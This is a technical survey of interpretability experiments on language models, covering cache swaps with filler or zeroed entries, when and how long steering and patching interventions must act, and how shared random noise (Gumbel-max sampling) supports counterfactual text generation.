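The main tests used greedy decoding on 100 problems from each of three datasets: GSM8K and two sets of Python programming tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. The results below are for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, where it solved 90% of the problems without a swap. The model has 36 layers, numbered from 0, so setting $L=27$ replaces the entries in the top nine layers.

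| Swap | Filler prompt | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Top nine layers ($L=27$), before any decode step | Below 87% | 1% |
| Top six layers ($L=30$), before any decode step | 88% | 48% |
| Top three layers ($L=33$), before any decode step | About the same as with no swap | About the same as with no swap |
| Decode steps needed to reach 87% at $L=27$ | 25 | About 170 |

With 100 problems, a score of 87% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so it isn't clearly lower than 90%. The difference between filler and zeros is far larger. Filler also needed fewer decode steps than zeros in the other three models (Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B) and on both programming datasets.

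The figure of 170 steps makes zeroing the cache look less harmful than it is. The median answer without a swap had 147 tokens, so at least half the answers had ended before step 170 and the swap never affected them. Accuracy would therefore recover as $W$ grew, even if zeroing the cache always ruined the rest of the text. The 25-step result for filler doesn't have this problem, because a typical answer still had more than 100 tokens left.

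### Why zeros do more than remove information

The model still attends to cache entries that have been set to zero. A key of all zeros gives a score of 0 with every query, which attention converts to a weight proportional to $e^0=1$. Suppose the prompt has 100 zeroed entries and the model has generated 10 tokens, each with a score of 2. The generated tokens have a combined weight of $10e^2\approx 74$, and the zeroed entries have 100. The zeroed entries take 57% of the attention but contribute nothing, so the layer's attention output shrinks to less than half of what the generated tokens alone would give.

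Zeroing the cache also removes parts of the prompt that have little to do with the question. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues note that models often concentrate attention on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are. The filler cache keeps ordinary keys and values at those positions, along with markers for the user's and assistant's turns. They describe this as preserving the prompt's form while removing its content. The experiment doesn't show which aspect of form matters, because the filler cache preserves the length, position, markers and first tokens all at once.

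The two kinds of failure look different in the outputs. With filler, the model could still write a sensible solution but had lost some of the details it needed. One problem was to find the price of a $100 dog-grooming session after a 30% discount. When the top nine layers were swapped for filler before any decode step, the model calculated a 10% discount and answered $90. When they were swapped for zeros, it repeated the word "dog". In a problem about two friends called Lily and Amy, the model with filler changed their names to Lia and Ava.

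The filler result shows that much of the collapse from zeroing the upper layers' entries comes from removing the cache's normal form. The collapse is therefore weak evidence that those entries hold essential information about the question. A donor should resemble the target's normal cache but leave out the information under test.

A prompt about something else adds misleading content, so it isn't a neutral replacement. The researchers tested this with programming problems, swapping the cache in layers 12 and above after 15 decode steps. The target task was to sort points by their distance from the origin using the merge sort algorithm. When the donor prompt asked for a merge sort of colours by brightness, the model wrote a function with the right name that compared brightness. When the donor prompt was about gaps between prime numbers, the model kept the function name but wrote code for finding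 primes. Across 180 problem variants, unrelated donors generally required more decode steps before the swap than related ones, and filler required the fewest.

Filler can still remove content that the scoring doesn't measure. In another sorting problem, the model used Python's built-in function instead of the requested merge sort, and its code passed every test.

### Does the answer take over from the prompt?

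Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues conclude that the upper layers need the prompt's form but not its content. The result at $L=30$ supports this for the top six layers, because the model solved 88% of the problems before it could restate anything. But the lower 30 layers still held the real question and could supply the details.

At $L=27$, the improvement over the first 25 steps may also occur because the model has by then written the important facts into its answer. Later tokens could attend to the names and numbers there instead of in the prompt. The function names in the sorting examples fit this explanation, since they were already in the text when the swap took place and survived while the rest of the task changed.

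Models that reason at length often begin by restating the problem. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes an opening stage in which DeepSeek-R1 reformulates the problem, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) identifies problem restatement as a separate category of reasoning sentence. The much shorter answers in the splice study may not follow this pattern.

*Random Attention* (2026), a study of how to shrink the cache during long reasoning, provides some evidence against this explanation. Losing the prompt's entries was catastrophic, whereas deleting random entries from the reasoning was not. If the reasoning had fully restated the problem, losing the prompt should have mattered less. But deleting the prompt also removes its form, so some of the damage may have the same cause as the damage from zeros.

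The generated tokens' cache entries are another possibility. The model computed them while it could still attend to the real question in every layer, and the splice did not change them. Such entries can hold conclusions that don't appear in the text, as Li found within prompts.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by making every answer begin with the same 25 neutral words before the swap, so that the text contains no facts about the problem. If the model still reached about 87% with filler in the top nine layers, the information must have come from the lower layers or from the entries for those 25 words. Recomputing those entries with the filler already in place would show how much they contributed.

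## How early must an intervention come, and how long must it last?

An intervention on a growing text has an onset (the pass on which it starts), a duration (the number of passes it covers) and a strength (how far it moves the state on each pass). For steering, these fit into one rule:

$$h'_t=h_t+\alpha_t v,\qquad \alpha_t=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } s\le t<s+k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

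The last prompt token is at $t=0$ and the first generated token is at $t=1$. An intervention starts at $t=s$, lasts for $k$ tokens and has strength $\alpha$. In the Spanish example, setting $s=0$ and $k=1$ steers only at "is", while setting $s=1$ and $k=2$ steers at "Madrid" and the comma.

Changing only one of the three can give the wrong answer. Suppose a model becomes polite once the strengths of the pushes at each step add up to 10, and its text becomes incoherent once they pass 40. At a strength of 1 per step, one step fails and 20 steps succeed, so politeness seems to need a long intervention. At a strength of 10 per step, one step succeeds and 20 steps make the text incoherent, so a short intervention looks better.

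Changing when an intervention starts can also change how long it lasts. If an intervention runs to the end of a 100-token response, as the cache swaps by Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues do, starting it halfway through halves its duration. Keeping the duration constant avoids this problem, but a late intervention still has less text to change, and the model may already have written its answer.

### The trajectory-commitment experiment

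Akarlar used patches to test timing in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers. The 61 prompts included plain factual ones, ones with false premises ("Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,") and ones about invented subjects ("The Krasnov Effect in quantum mechanics describes"). For 27 of them, repeated sampling gave both correct and false answers. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with "Naypyidaw", which is correct, and sometimes with "Yangon". A program classified each answer as correct, false or neither by searching it for listed phrases.

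The patching experiment ran three trials on each of eight prompts, chosen from the 27, for a total of 24 trials per combination of layer and step. In a correction trial, the target was a false run and the donor a correct one, while a corruption trial reversed these roles. Akarlar first patched each layer at step 1, when the model processes the first generated token, and then compared different steps and longer windows at layer 20.

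| Patch | False answers corrected | Correct answers corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, best layer | 33.3% (layer 24) | 87.5% (layer 20) |
| Step 1, average over all layers | 16% | 68% |
| Layer 20, one step at a time | 29.2% at step 1, 12.5% by step 3 | 58–67% at every step |
| Layer 20, window of one step | 12.5% | 58.3% |
| Layer 20, window of four steps | 33.3% | 75.0% |

Corrections were compared with three controls. Patching in a state from a correct answer to a different prompt gave a correct answer in 12.5% of trials, as did patching in a state from another false answer to the same prompt. Sampling again without a patch gave a correct answer in 10.4%. The peak correction rate of 33.3% differs from the rate without a patch (p = 0.025) and from the different-prompt control (p = 0.056).

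Akarlar interprets the results in terms of attractors. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a changing system tends towards, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Its basin is the region from which the system ends up there. On this account, false answers have a deep basin. One push is enough to move a correct run into it, but a false run needs several pushes in a row to get out. In an earlier attempt on the same model, Akarlar removed a direction associated with false answers from the residual stream during generation, but the signal reappeared in later layers within two or three steps.

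### Do the patches explain the results?

The comparison of steps began at step 0, the last prompt token. Donor and target share a prompt, so their states there are identical, as Akarlar's measurements confirm, and a patch at step 0 changes nothing. Yet corruption at layer 20 was 58–67% at every step, so even after a step 0 patch, more than half of the originally correct runs ended in false answers. This is probably because the model sampled a new continuation, and these prompts often lead to false answers.

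The results by layer point the same way. Adding up all 672 trials in each direction gives:

| Final answer | False target, correct donor | Correct target, false donor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16% | 15% |
| False | 67% | 68% |
| Neither | 17% | 17% |

The two kinds of trial began with opposite runs and inserted opposite states, but they ended with almost the same mix of answers. If each patched run drew a new answer from the model's usual mix, the "asymmetry" between correction and corruption would only mean that these prompts produce more false answers than correct ones. Alternatively, the target's text and the donor's state may have had opposite effects that cancelled out. In that case, the control in which both runs were false should have produced clearly fewer correct answers than 16%. It produced 12.5%, though 24 trials are too few to rule out a modest difference.

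The corruption experiment had no control, which would have measured how often a correct run turns false when it continues without a patch. Akarlar instead compares corruption with the 10.4% of new samples that were correct. False answers were already common, at 55% of the original samples for the 27 prompts, compared with 32% correct. The eight patched prompts probably produce false answers even more often, since only 10.4% of their new samples were correct.

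Picking the best of 28 layers would also be expected to produce peaks this high by chance. If the true correction rate were 16% in every layer, at least one layer would reach 33.3% in about 55% of repeated experiments. A true corruption rate of 68% in every layer would produce a peak of 87.5% about as often. Akarlar did not correct for testing many layers and describes the best-layer results as exploratory.

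The evidence for longer windows is weaker still. The paper gives the correction rate for a single patch at layer 20, step 1 as 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3%. The last figure may belong to layer 24, but the other three come from separate tests of the same condition. The corruption rate for the same patch also varies, from 87.5% in one test to 58.3% in another. The correction rate rose from 12.5% with a one-step window to 33.3% with a four-step window, but this is a change from 3 to 8 successes in 24 trials (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.17).

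Even with better controls, a patch at step 1 would mix the effect of the word already begun with the effect of any deeper commitment by the model. By then, one run has processed the start of "Naypyidaw" and the other the start of "Yangon", so the donor's state carries the identity of its first token. In an early layer it carries little else, so inserting it is close to swapping the word. The paper also reports that the two groups' predictions were identical at step 0 and clearly different at step 1 for 23 of 25 prompts. Two runs that read different words would show this pattern whether or not the model had committed to anything deeper. An experimenter could separate the two effects by choosing pairs that begin with the same tokens and only later give different answers, or by comparing the patch with a run in which only the word changes.

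Akarlar also predicted each prompt's rate of false answers from the state at its last token, before generation began. The correlation reached 0.78 at layer 15 but was already 0.62 at layer 0. The state did not reliably predict the rate within the false-premise prompts or within the prompts about invented subjects. It mostly distinguished types of prompt, so the correlation is poor evidence that a particular false answer is determined before the model starts writing.

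### Starting to reason

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report a clearer timing effect in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break a model's state into many features, only a few active at once. They looked for features that were more active when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning than when it asked for a direct answer, then increased those features for a single pass under the direct-answer prompt.

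On GSM8K, increasing one feature on the first generation step raised the accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B from 24.5% to 73.3%. Asking the model to reason gave 79.3%. Increasing one to ten features in the same way raised accuracy by 25 to 66 percentage points in six models.

He and colleagues then moved the one-step intervention later in LLaMA-3.1-8B. With one feature, almost all the benefit disappeared when they intervened after the first step. With ten features, the benefit faded gradually as the intervention moved later. Their "first generation step", which Akarlar calls step 0, is the pass that produces the first new token, so the most effective intervention acted at the end of the prompt.

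The first tokens help explain why the intervention had to come so early. In one example, the unsteered model's most likely first tokens included a dollar sign, "16" and "12", whereas the steered model was more likely to begin with "Let", a common way to start an explanation. Once the model has written "16", it is unlikely to go on to work through the problem. Direct answers averaged only 17 tokens, and some ended after about three, so a later intervention could come after the answer or not happen at all. The researchers also chose the feature and its strength for the first step, and a different choice might work better later. The result therefore shows how early a short answer is settled, and it may not generalize well to a 500-token essay.

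### One token, five tokens or the whole answer

Prefix Steering, the method by Zhu and Zhu that steers briefly from the last prompt token, varies both duration and strength.

The idea comes from their theorem about replacing an added prompt word with one steered token. Suppose the last prompt token has attention weight $a_n$ and value $v_n$, and an added instruction word would have weight $a_p$ and value $v_p$. One steered token can stand in for both if its weight becomes $a_n+a_p$ and its value becomes

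$$\frac{a_nv_n+a_pv_p}{a_n+a_p}.$$

If the token has a weight of 3 and the instruction has a weight of 1, the steered token needs a weight of 4 and a value that is three-quarters its own and one-quarter the instruction's. This requires a steering vector that can change the token's key without changing its value, and a query that responds to the change in the key. The theorem holds the other states fixed, but real steering alters later layers and tokens. The theorem therefore motivates the method but does not prove that one steered token can replace an instruction.

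A further result describes how strength can replace duration. Suppose an experimenter steers a set of positions $S$ with strength $\lambda$ and wants a similar effect from one position $j$. The predicted strength is

$$\beta^*=\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S}a_i}{a_j}.$$

If position $j$ receives a twentieth of the attention that goes to the whole set, steering it alone takes 20 times the strength to match steering the whole set. Zhu and Zhu tested this on OLMo 3 7B by comparing 128 steered tokens at a strength of 0.1 with a single steered token. Of the strengths they tried, the predicted one came closest to matching the head's output. That strength may still be the wrong choice for controlling behaviour, since matching full steering could also reproduce the damage that full steering does.

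The behavioural tests covered Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, and ending a maths solution with the answer either in a box or in plain text. For each duration, Zhu and Zhu tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of the model's states. Of the settings that kept at least 80% of the unsteered model's score on a test of general ability, they chose the one that gave the most control. The tuning set had 50 examples.

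| Duration | Control over the behaviour | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| One token | Often close to full steering | Usually best preserved |
| Five tokens | Usually higher than with one token | Somewhat lower |
| Every token | Highest in some settings | Often clearly lower |

These comparisons are fairer than ones that use the same strength for every duration, but the strengths tested differed by factors of ten. If steering every token works best at a strength of 0.3, the comparison understates how well it can work, because the nearest strengths tested were 0.1 and 1. A finer search might narrow the gap.

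The maths tasks give the best evidence of lasting effects. Zhu and Zhu steered the start of a solution that could run to 4,096 tokens and often changed the format of its last line. When steering produces a refusal, the opening "Sorry" may be enough to explain the rest of the answer, but an opening word is less likely to determine whether the final answer is boxed. The steering vector came from the difference between prompts with and without the formatting instruction, so the steered token may act like a stored instruction that the model can still attend to at the end. Alternatively, the model may have mentioned the format early in its solution.

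### Just before the verb

The best time to start an intervention isn't always the beginning of generation. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that represent tense (past, present or future) and aspect (such as "is driving" or "has driven"). They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B at every generation step and measured the share of outputs that had the intended form and weren't garbled. When they steered tense in freely chosen sentences, the share was 94% for Llama and 96% for Qwen. It was at most 73% when the prompt called for a different form.

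They then compared eight steering positions by hand on two tasks, repeating a sentence and changing its tense, with three examples for each task. The table shows the results of steering Llama towards the past.

| Where they steered | Task: repeat "It is snowing." | Task: put "It was snowing." into the present |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| All verb tokens in the prompt's last sentence | It was snowing. | It is snowing. |
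| Last prompt token | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Generated token before the verb | It was snowing. | It was snowing. |
| Generated verb tokens | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Every generation step | It was a day… | It was a year… |

Steering works at "It", because the model predicts the verb at that position. Steering at "is" comes too late, since the model has already generated the present-tense verb. Steering at every step does produce "was", but the vector keeps changing the activations after the verb, and the sentence goes off topic.

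Steering the last prompt token had no effect here, although that is where Zhu and Zhu start. At that position the model predicts "It", which has no tense, so steering there could affect the verb only through the cache. The two studies also built their vectors differently, Zhu and Zhu from states at the last prompt token and Klerings and colleagues from the combined states of every token in a sentence. A suitable vector at a higher strength might have worked at the last prompt token. With so few examples, this study is better evidence that steering has to come before the word it is meant to change than it is for any general ranking of positions.

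### Comparing positions at different strengths

Steering 50 prompt tokens makes 50 times as many edits as steering one at the same strength, so the effects of position and strength are hard to separate. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore used a different range of strengths for each way of intervening. They tested 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B, steering every prompt token by default. A language model labelled each answer as normal, related to the concept or corrupted.

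They fitted a straight line to the share of successful answers as strength increased, then divided its slope by the length of the steering vector. This measures how much each unit of strength raises the success rate. If steering all prompt tokens gives a steeper slope than steering only the last one, the reason could simply be that each unit applies to more tokens. A more useful comparison would be how many answers steering at each position can change before, say, 5% become corrupted.

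The necessary strength also varies from prompt to prompt. Gao and colleagues recorded the strength at which a concept first appeared in each answer. When adding the concept changed the model's state in a similar direction for two prompts, those prompts were no more likely than other pairs to need similar strengths (correlation -0.03). A test of duration that uses one strength for every prompt will therefore steer some too weakly and others too strongly. Success at a longer duration may come mostly from prompts that needed stronger steering.

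The scale of intervention strength also differs between models. Klerings and colleagues needed strengths of about 5–25 for Llama and 100–250 for Qwen, whose states are generally larger. Zhu and Zhu report strength as a fraction of the state's usual length, which makes such figures easier to compare.

### Schedules that fade

Instead of stopping suddenly, an intervention can start strongly and weaken. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* uses

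$$\alpha_t=\frac{\alpha}{(1+\omega t)^r},$$

where $\omega$ and $r$ control how quickly the strength falls, and $t=0$ is the first steered step. The study steered Gemma 2 models towards step-by-step reasoning. At a constant strength of 600, the 2-billion-parameter model just repeated "Since". Constant steering at 200 left some of its accuracy intact but still did worse than a fading schedule.

For the 9-billion-parameter model, the best setting on GSM8K was $\alpha=400$, $\omega=0.5$ and $r=3$, which gives strengths of 400, 119, 50, 26 and 15 on the first five steps. The strengths after the first step never add up to more than 62% of the first, so most of the intervention happens in the first few steps. Schedules that decayed more slowly, with $r=1$ or $r=2$, gave lower accuracy.

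With that setting, the model's answers contained the correct number for 52.2% of the questions, compared with 22.4% without steering. Adding the word "to" to the input gave 51.6%. For the 2-billion-parameter model, fading steering gave 18.9% and adding "Since" gave 18.4%. Strong steering at the start may therefore do little more than choose a useful first word. The study didn't compare the schedule with steering that stops after one step, so the weaker steering in later steps may contribute nothing.

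Decaying schedules can last for very different lengths of time. In one comparison, Zhu and Zhu used an exponential schedule that takes about 89 tokens to fall to half strength. The total strength it applies is about 128 times the initial strength, compared with 1.6 times for the Gemma schedule above. They also tested a linear schedule and two methods that adjust the strength as the model writes. Some of these gave more control than steering one or five tokens, but none consistently improved both control and general ability.

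### What applies to patching?

Neither steering nor patching can change a word the model has already chosen, so both must start before that point. A single early patch can also start written reasoning, as it often did in the experiment by Mehrafarin and colleagues.

Durations are harder to carry over because an ordinary patch has no strength to adjust, but an experimenter can add one by moving only part of the way towards the donor's state:

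$$h'=h^{\text{target}}+\lambda\,(h^{\text{donor}}-h^{\text{target}}).$$

At $\lambda=0$ the intervention changes nothing, and at $\lambda=1$ it is an ordinary patch. Above 1, it moves the activation past the donor's state and becomes a kind of steering. If one step of steering works only at ten times the usual strength, a one-step patch may be unable to match it, because the donor's state may not be that far away.

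An ordinary patch changes the state by the distance between the original and patched-in states, which varies across layers and steps. In the Myanmar example, this distance is zero at the last prompt token and becomes large as soon as the runs have processed different words. A patch at step 3 may therefore have more effect than one at step 1 just because it changes the state more. Reporting the distance for each step would make onsets easier to compare.

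Long interventions can also have different side effects in steering and patching. Repeated steering can make the model repeat a word, as in "Since Since Since", whereas repeated patching is more likely to copy the donor's words or insert mismatched states. A short intervention may be safer in both cases.

### Behaviours that may need more than a push

A short intervention is most likely to be enough when the text it produces keeps the behaviour going. An apology leads to the rest of a refusal, and a sentence that begins to explain a calculation leads to the next step. Language may work the same way, since opening a reply in German makes the model much more likely to continue in German.

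An early intervention can also affect a behaviour that appears at a single later point if the cache preserves the relevant information, as the formatting results suggest. If the cache doesn't preserve it, a well-timed intervention may work better than a longer one. Steering applied just before the verb changed "is" to "was" without disturbing the rest of the sentence, but steering throughout failed to do this.

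Continued intervention seems most useful when the prompt or the growing text keeps pulling the model back towards its original behaviour, as the long maths prompts may have done in Bao and colleagues' study. Zhu and Zhu leave open how well brief steering works in longer texts and in tasks that need control at several stages. For instance, a model writing a story that must avoid a common word could fail in any sentence.

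Calculations may also need support beyond the opening of the answer. He et al. suppressed 25 reasoning features in Qwen3-4B throughout both the answer and a prompt that asked for step-by-step work. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, but the answers stayed about as long, at 479 tokens compared with 421, so something other than the decision to start reasoning had gone wrong. Because the suppression never stopped, the experiment doesn't show when those features mattered.

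To find out, an experimenter could suppress them only during the prompt, only for the first 20 generated tokens, or only after that. For a behaviour that steering adds, the equivalent test is to steer until the behaviour appears, stop, and measure how long it lasts. Each duration needs its own search for the best strength, and the clean run should continue from the same text when steering stops. If the clean run keeps up the behaviour equally well, the text alone is enough to sustain it.

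## What does a fixed random seed hold constant?

A clean run and a patched run that sample their tokens can differ by chance alone, so experimenters often give both the same random seed, the number that starts a random number generator. Sharing a seed fixes only the sequence of random numbers. The model still computes probabilities at each step, and the sampler combines them with the random numbers to choose a token. If a patch changes the probabilities, the same random number can select a different token, and from then on the two runs process different texts.

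The tokens must be free to differ between runs, because they carry much of the effect the experimenter wants to measure. Ideally, a shared seed would make the runs differ only where the patch's changes to the token probabilities require it. How close a shared seed comes to this ideal depends on how the sampler uses the random numbers.

### Greedy decoding and single seeds

Greedy decoding removes sampling noise, but it yields only one text per prompt in each condition. Comparing these texts shows whether a patch changed the top choice, but not how much probability it moved. Suppose a clean model continues the prompt about Myanmar's capital with "Yangon" 55% of the time and "Naypyidaw" 45%. A patch that lowers "Yangon" to 51% doesn't change the greedy answer, but one that lowers it to 49% changes the answer to "Naypyidaw".

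Running the model with and without the patch using seed 42 gives only one pair of texts, and the same patch might have no visible effect with seed 43. The experimenter needs to run both conditions with each of many seeds.

### One random number for all tokens

Suppose the model is choosing between tokens A, B and C, and a patch changes their probabilities. Cumulative sampling, also called inverse transform sampling, divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability. The sampler then draws one random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains it.

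| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean probability | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Clean stretch | 0–0.30 | 0.30–0.70 | 0.70–1 |
| Patched probability | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Patched stretch | 0–0.10 | 0.10–0.65 | 0.65–1 |

If the draw is 0.68, the clean run chooses B and the patched run chooses C, even though the patch raised B's probability by 15 percentage points and C's by only 5. This happens because A, which comes first on the line, shrank and moved B's stretch to the left, so 0.68 now falls in C's stretch.

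The order of the tokens therefore affects how often the two runs disagree, although it has no effect on the probabilities. Over all possible draws, the runs disagree 25% of the time with the order A, B, C, 20% with B, A, C, and 35% with A, C, B. In a real vocabulary, the order may follow the tokens' ID numbers.

More candidate tokens can make the problem worse. Suppose ten tokens each have a probability of 0.10, and a patch moves 0.02 from the first to the last. All nine boundaries between the stretches shift by 0.02, so 18% of draws select a different token even though only 2% of the probability moved.

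### One random number for each token

Gumbel-max sampling gives every token its own random number. The sampler adds this noise to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the highest total:

$$\text{choice}=\arg\max_i\,(\log p_i+g_i),\qquad g_i=-\log(-\log u_i),$$

where each $u_i$ is a uniform draw between 0 and 1. The values $g_i$ follow the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token win with exactly its own probability. An equivalent way to see this is as a race in which token $i$ finishes at time $-\log(u_i)/p_i$. A token with twice the probability runs twice as fast on average and is twice as likely to come first. PyTorch's default sampler works this way, according to Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*.

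With one possible set of noise values, the example becomes:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, the same in both runs | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Clean total | −1.00 | −0.02 | −0.20 |
| Patched total | −2.10 | 0.30 | −0.05 |

B wins both times, and it would do so with any noise that made it win in the clean run. The patch multiplies B's probability by 1.375, which adds $\log 1.375\approx 0.32$ to its total. It adds only 0.15 to C's total and takes 1.10 from A's. Since B was already ahead and gains the most, neither of the others can overtake it. In general, if $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities before and after the patch, token $i$ can give way to token $j$ only if

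$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j}>\frac{p'_i}{p_i}.$$

Oberst and Sontag (2019) introduced this property, which they called counterfactual stability, in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* and proved that Gumbel-max sampling has it. They wanted to know how a particular patient would have fared under a different treatment policy. Cumulative sampling lacks the property, as the draw of 0.68 shows.

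Under stability, a token can still be replaced when its probability rises, if another token's probability rises by a larger factor. In the example, 2% of draws switch from C to B for this reason. Another 20% switch from A to a different token, so the two runs disagree in 22% of draws.

### How often the choices disagree

The lowest possible rate of disagreement is the total variation $d$, which is 0.20 in this example. Gumbel-max sampling produces slightly more disagreement than this because each run chooses without using the other's probabilities. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) analyses this situation as a game in which two people want to pick the same item. They share random numbers but can't communicate, and each must follow their own probabilities.

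Daliri and colleagues show that both runs choose token $j$ with a probability of at least

$$\frac{\min(p_j,p'_j)}{\sum_i\max(p_i,p'_i)}.$$

The smaller probabilities of all tokens add up to $1-d$ and the larger ones to $1+d$. The runs therefore agree with probability at least $(1-d)/(1+d)$, and

$$P(\text{disagree})\le 1-\frac{1-d}{1+d}=\frac{2d}{1+d}.$$

For $d=0.20$, the bound is 33% and the actual rate is 22%. In the ten-token case, the bound is 3.9% and the actual rate is 3.6%, which is a fifth of the rate under cumulative sampling. The small excess over $d$ adds up in long texts. If $d$ is 0.02 at every step, the bound guarantees only that at least 14% of pairs still match after 50 tokens, compared with 36% under the best possible pairing.

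*Optimality of Correlated Sampling Strategies* (2016) established that no method without communication can guarantee a higher match rate for every pair of distributions. A small example from Daliri and colleagues shows why. Three runs each choose one of three tokens. Each run gives zero probability to a different token and 0.5 to each of the other two, so the total variation between any two runs is 0.5. All three runs can never choose the same token, so at most one pair can match at a time. Some pair must therefore match in no more than a third of draws, which is the same figure the formula gives.

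With actual language models, agreement is usually higher than in the worst case. When Daliri and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model with those of a 2-billion-parameter one, Gumbel-max sampling often came close to the highest possible agreement. If only two tokens have nonzero probability, it reaches that maximum.

An experimenter who has both runs' token probabilities can always reach the maximum chance that the runs choose the same token. The patched run keeps the clean run's token $i$ with probability $\min(1,p'_i/p_i)$ and otherwise draws from the tokens whose probabilities rose. But the patched text then depends on the clean text as well as the seed. With Gumbel-max sampling, each text depends only on its own run and the shared noise, so an experimenter who patches 30 layers in turn can compare all 30 texts with one another.

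### Recovering the noise behind a finished text

To reuse noise, the experimenter normally has to save it or the seed that produced it. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) worked out how to recover suitable noise from the text alone. They wanted to generate counterfactuals, which show what a particular text would have been if an altered model had written it with the same noise. Ordinary sampling from the altered model shows only what it tends to write.

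Their structural model separates the network's computation from the sampler's randomness. At each step, the network computes logits deterministically from the preceding tokens. The sampler adds independent Gumbel noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. Using log probabilities instead of logits would shift every total by the same amount, so the chosen token would be the same. Once the noise is fixed, the whole text is determined. An intervention changes the network's weights or hidden states but not the noise.

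To recover the noise for an observed text, Ravfogel and colleagues run the original model over it and do the following at each position:

1. Draw a winning total for the observed token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log\sum_w e^{\ell_w}$, where $\ell_w$ is the logit of token $w$.
2. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, allowing only values below the winning total.
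3. Subtract each token's logit from its total, which leaves its noise.

Suppose the clean run in the example chose B with a winning total of 0.50. The totals for A and C must then be below 0.50, and B's noise is $0.50-\log 0.40\approx 1.42$. With the recovered noise, the original model reproduces the observed text and the altered model generates a counterfactual. If the counterfactual is longer than the original, the extra positions use fresh noise. Many noise values could have produced the same text, so each recovery gives only one of the text's possible counterfactuals.

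### What the interventions changed

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of five interventions.

| Intervention | Model | Intended change |
|---|---|---|
| Weight edit with MEMIT, a method for changing stored facts | GPT2-XL | The Louvre is in Rome |
| Weight edit with MEMIT | GPT2-XL | Koalas live in New Zealand |
| Gender steering | GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B | States from men's biographies resemble those from women's |
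| Honesty steering | Llama 3 8B | More truthful answers |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3 8B | Following instructions |

For each pair of models, the researchers took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences and had the original model continue each by up to 25 tokens. These texts were rarely related to the intended change, so an ideal intervention would have barely altered them. The researchers compared each original with its counterfactual by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, scaled by length.

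The MEMIT edits had the smallest side effects, with an average distance of 10–15%. That average probably comes from a minority of texts that changed a lot. The paper prints five randomly chosen pairs of texts for each edit, and in both sets the two texts are identical in four of the five pairs. In the fifth pair for the koala edit, the original text places a species in Mexico and Central America, while the edited model's text places it in Switzerland and Italy. For steering and instruction tuning, the two texts differ in every randomly chosen pair.

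Edit distance overstates some of these side effects. If an intervention slightly favours one harmless wording over another early in a sentence, everything after it may change too, and each difference adds to the distance. Some counterfactuals replaced one correct statement with another, or one invented statement with another. The distance between two independent texts from the original model would be a useful comparison, since it shows how large edit distance becomes when the runs share only a prompt.

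A further test used 75 GPT2-XL texts that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed the museum in Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. The 45.4% figure probably makes the edit look weaker than it was, for two reasons. Three of the 13 prompts already contained the word "Paris", and the researchers kept only texts in which Paris had appeared. To illustrate the effect of that selection, if the original model gave "Paris" a probability of 60% and the edited model gave it 30%, with "Rome" as the only alternative, shared noise would keep "Paris" in half of the texts that originally contained it, rather than in 30% of them.

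Other details changed along with the city. In one original text, Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in 1308, but in its counterfactual, Pope Hadrian founded it in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that such changes could be side effects of the edit or associations with Rome that the model already had. An experimenter could separate these explanations by typing "Rome" into the unedited text and letting the original model continue with the same noise. If the pope still appears, the word "Rome" is enough to explain the change without the edit to the model.

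### Different noise, different counterfactuals

The main objection to this method is that a model's probabilities don't determine its counterfactuals. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability after | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose the original run produced outcome 2. If a cumulative sampler orders the outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4, the counterfactual is always outcome 3. If it orders them 1, 2, 4, 3, the counterfactual is always outcome 4. Under Gumbel-max sampling, the counterfactual is still outcome 2 about 77% of the time and outcome 4 otherwise. All three samplers produce the same probabilities before and after the change, so we cannot determine from the outputs which counterfactual is right, however many we collect.

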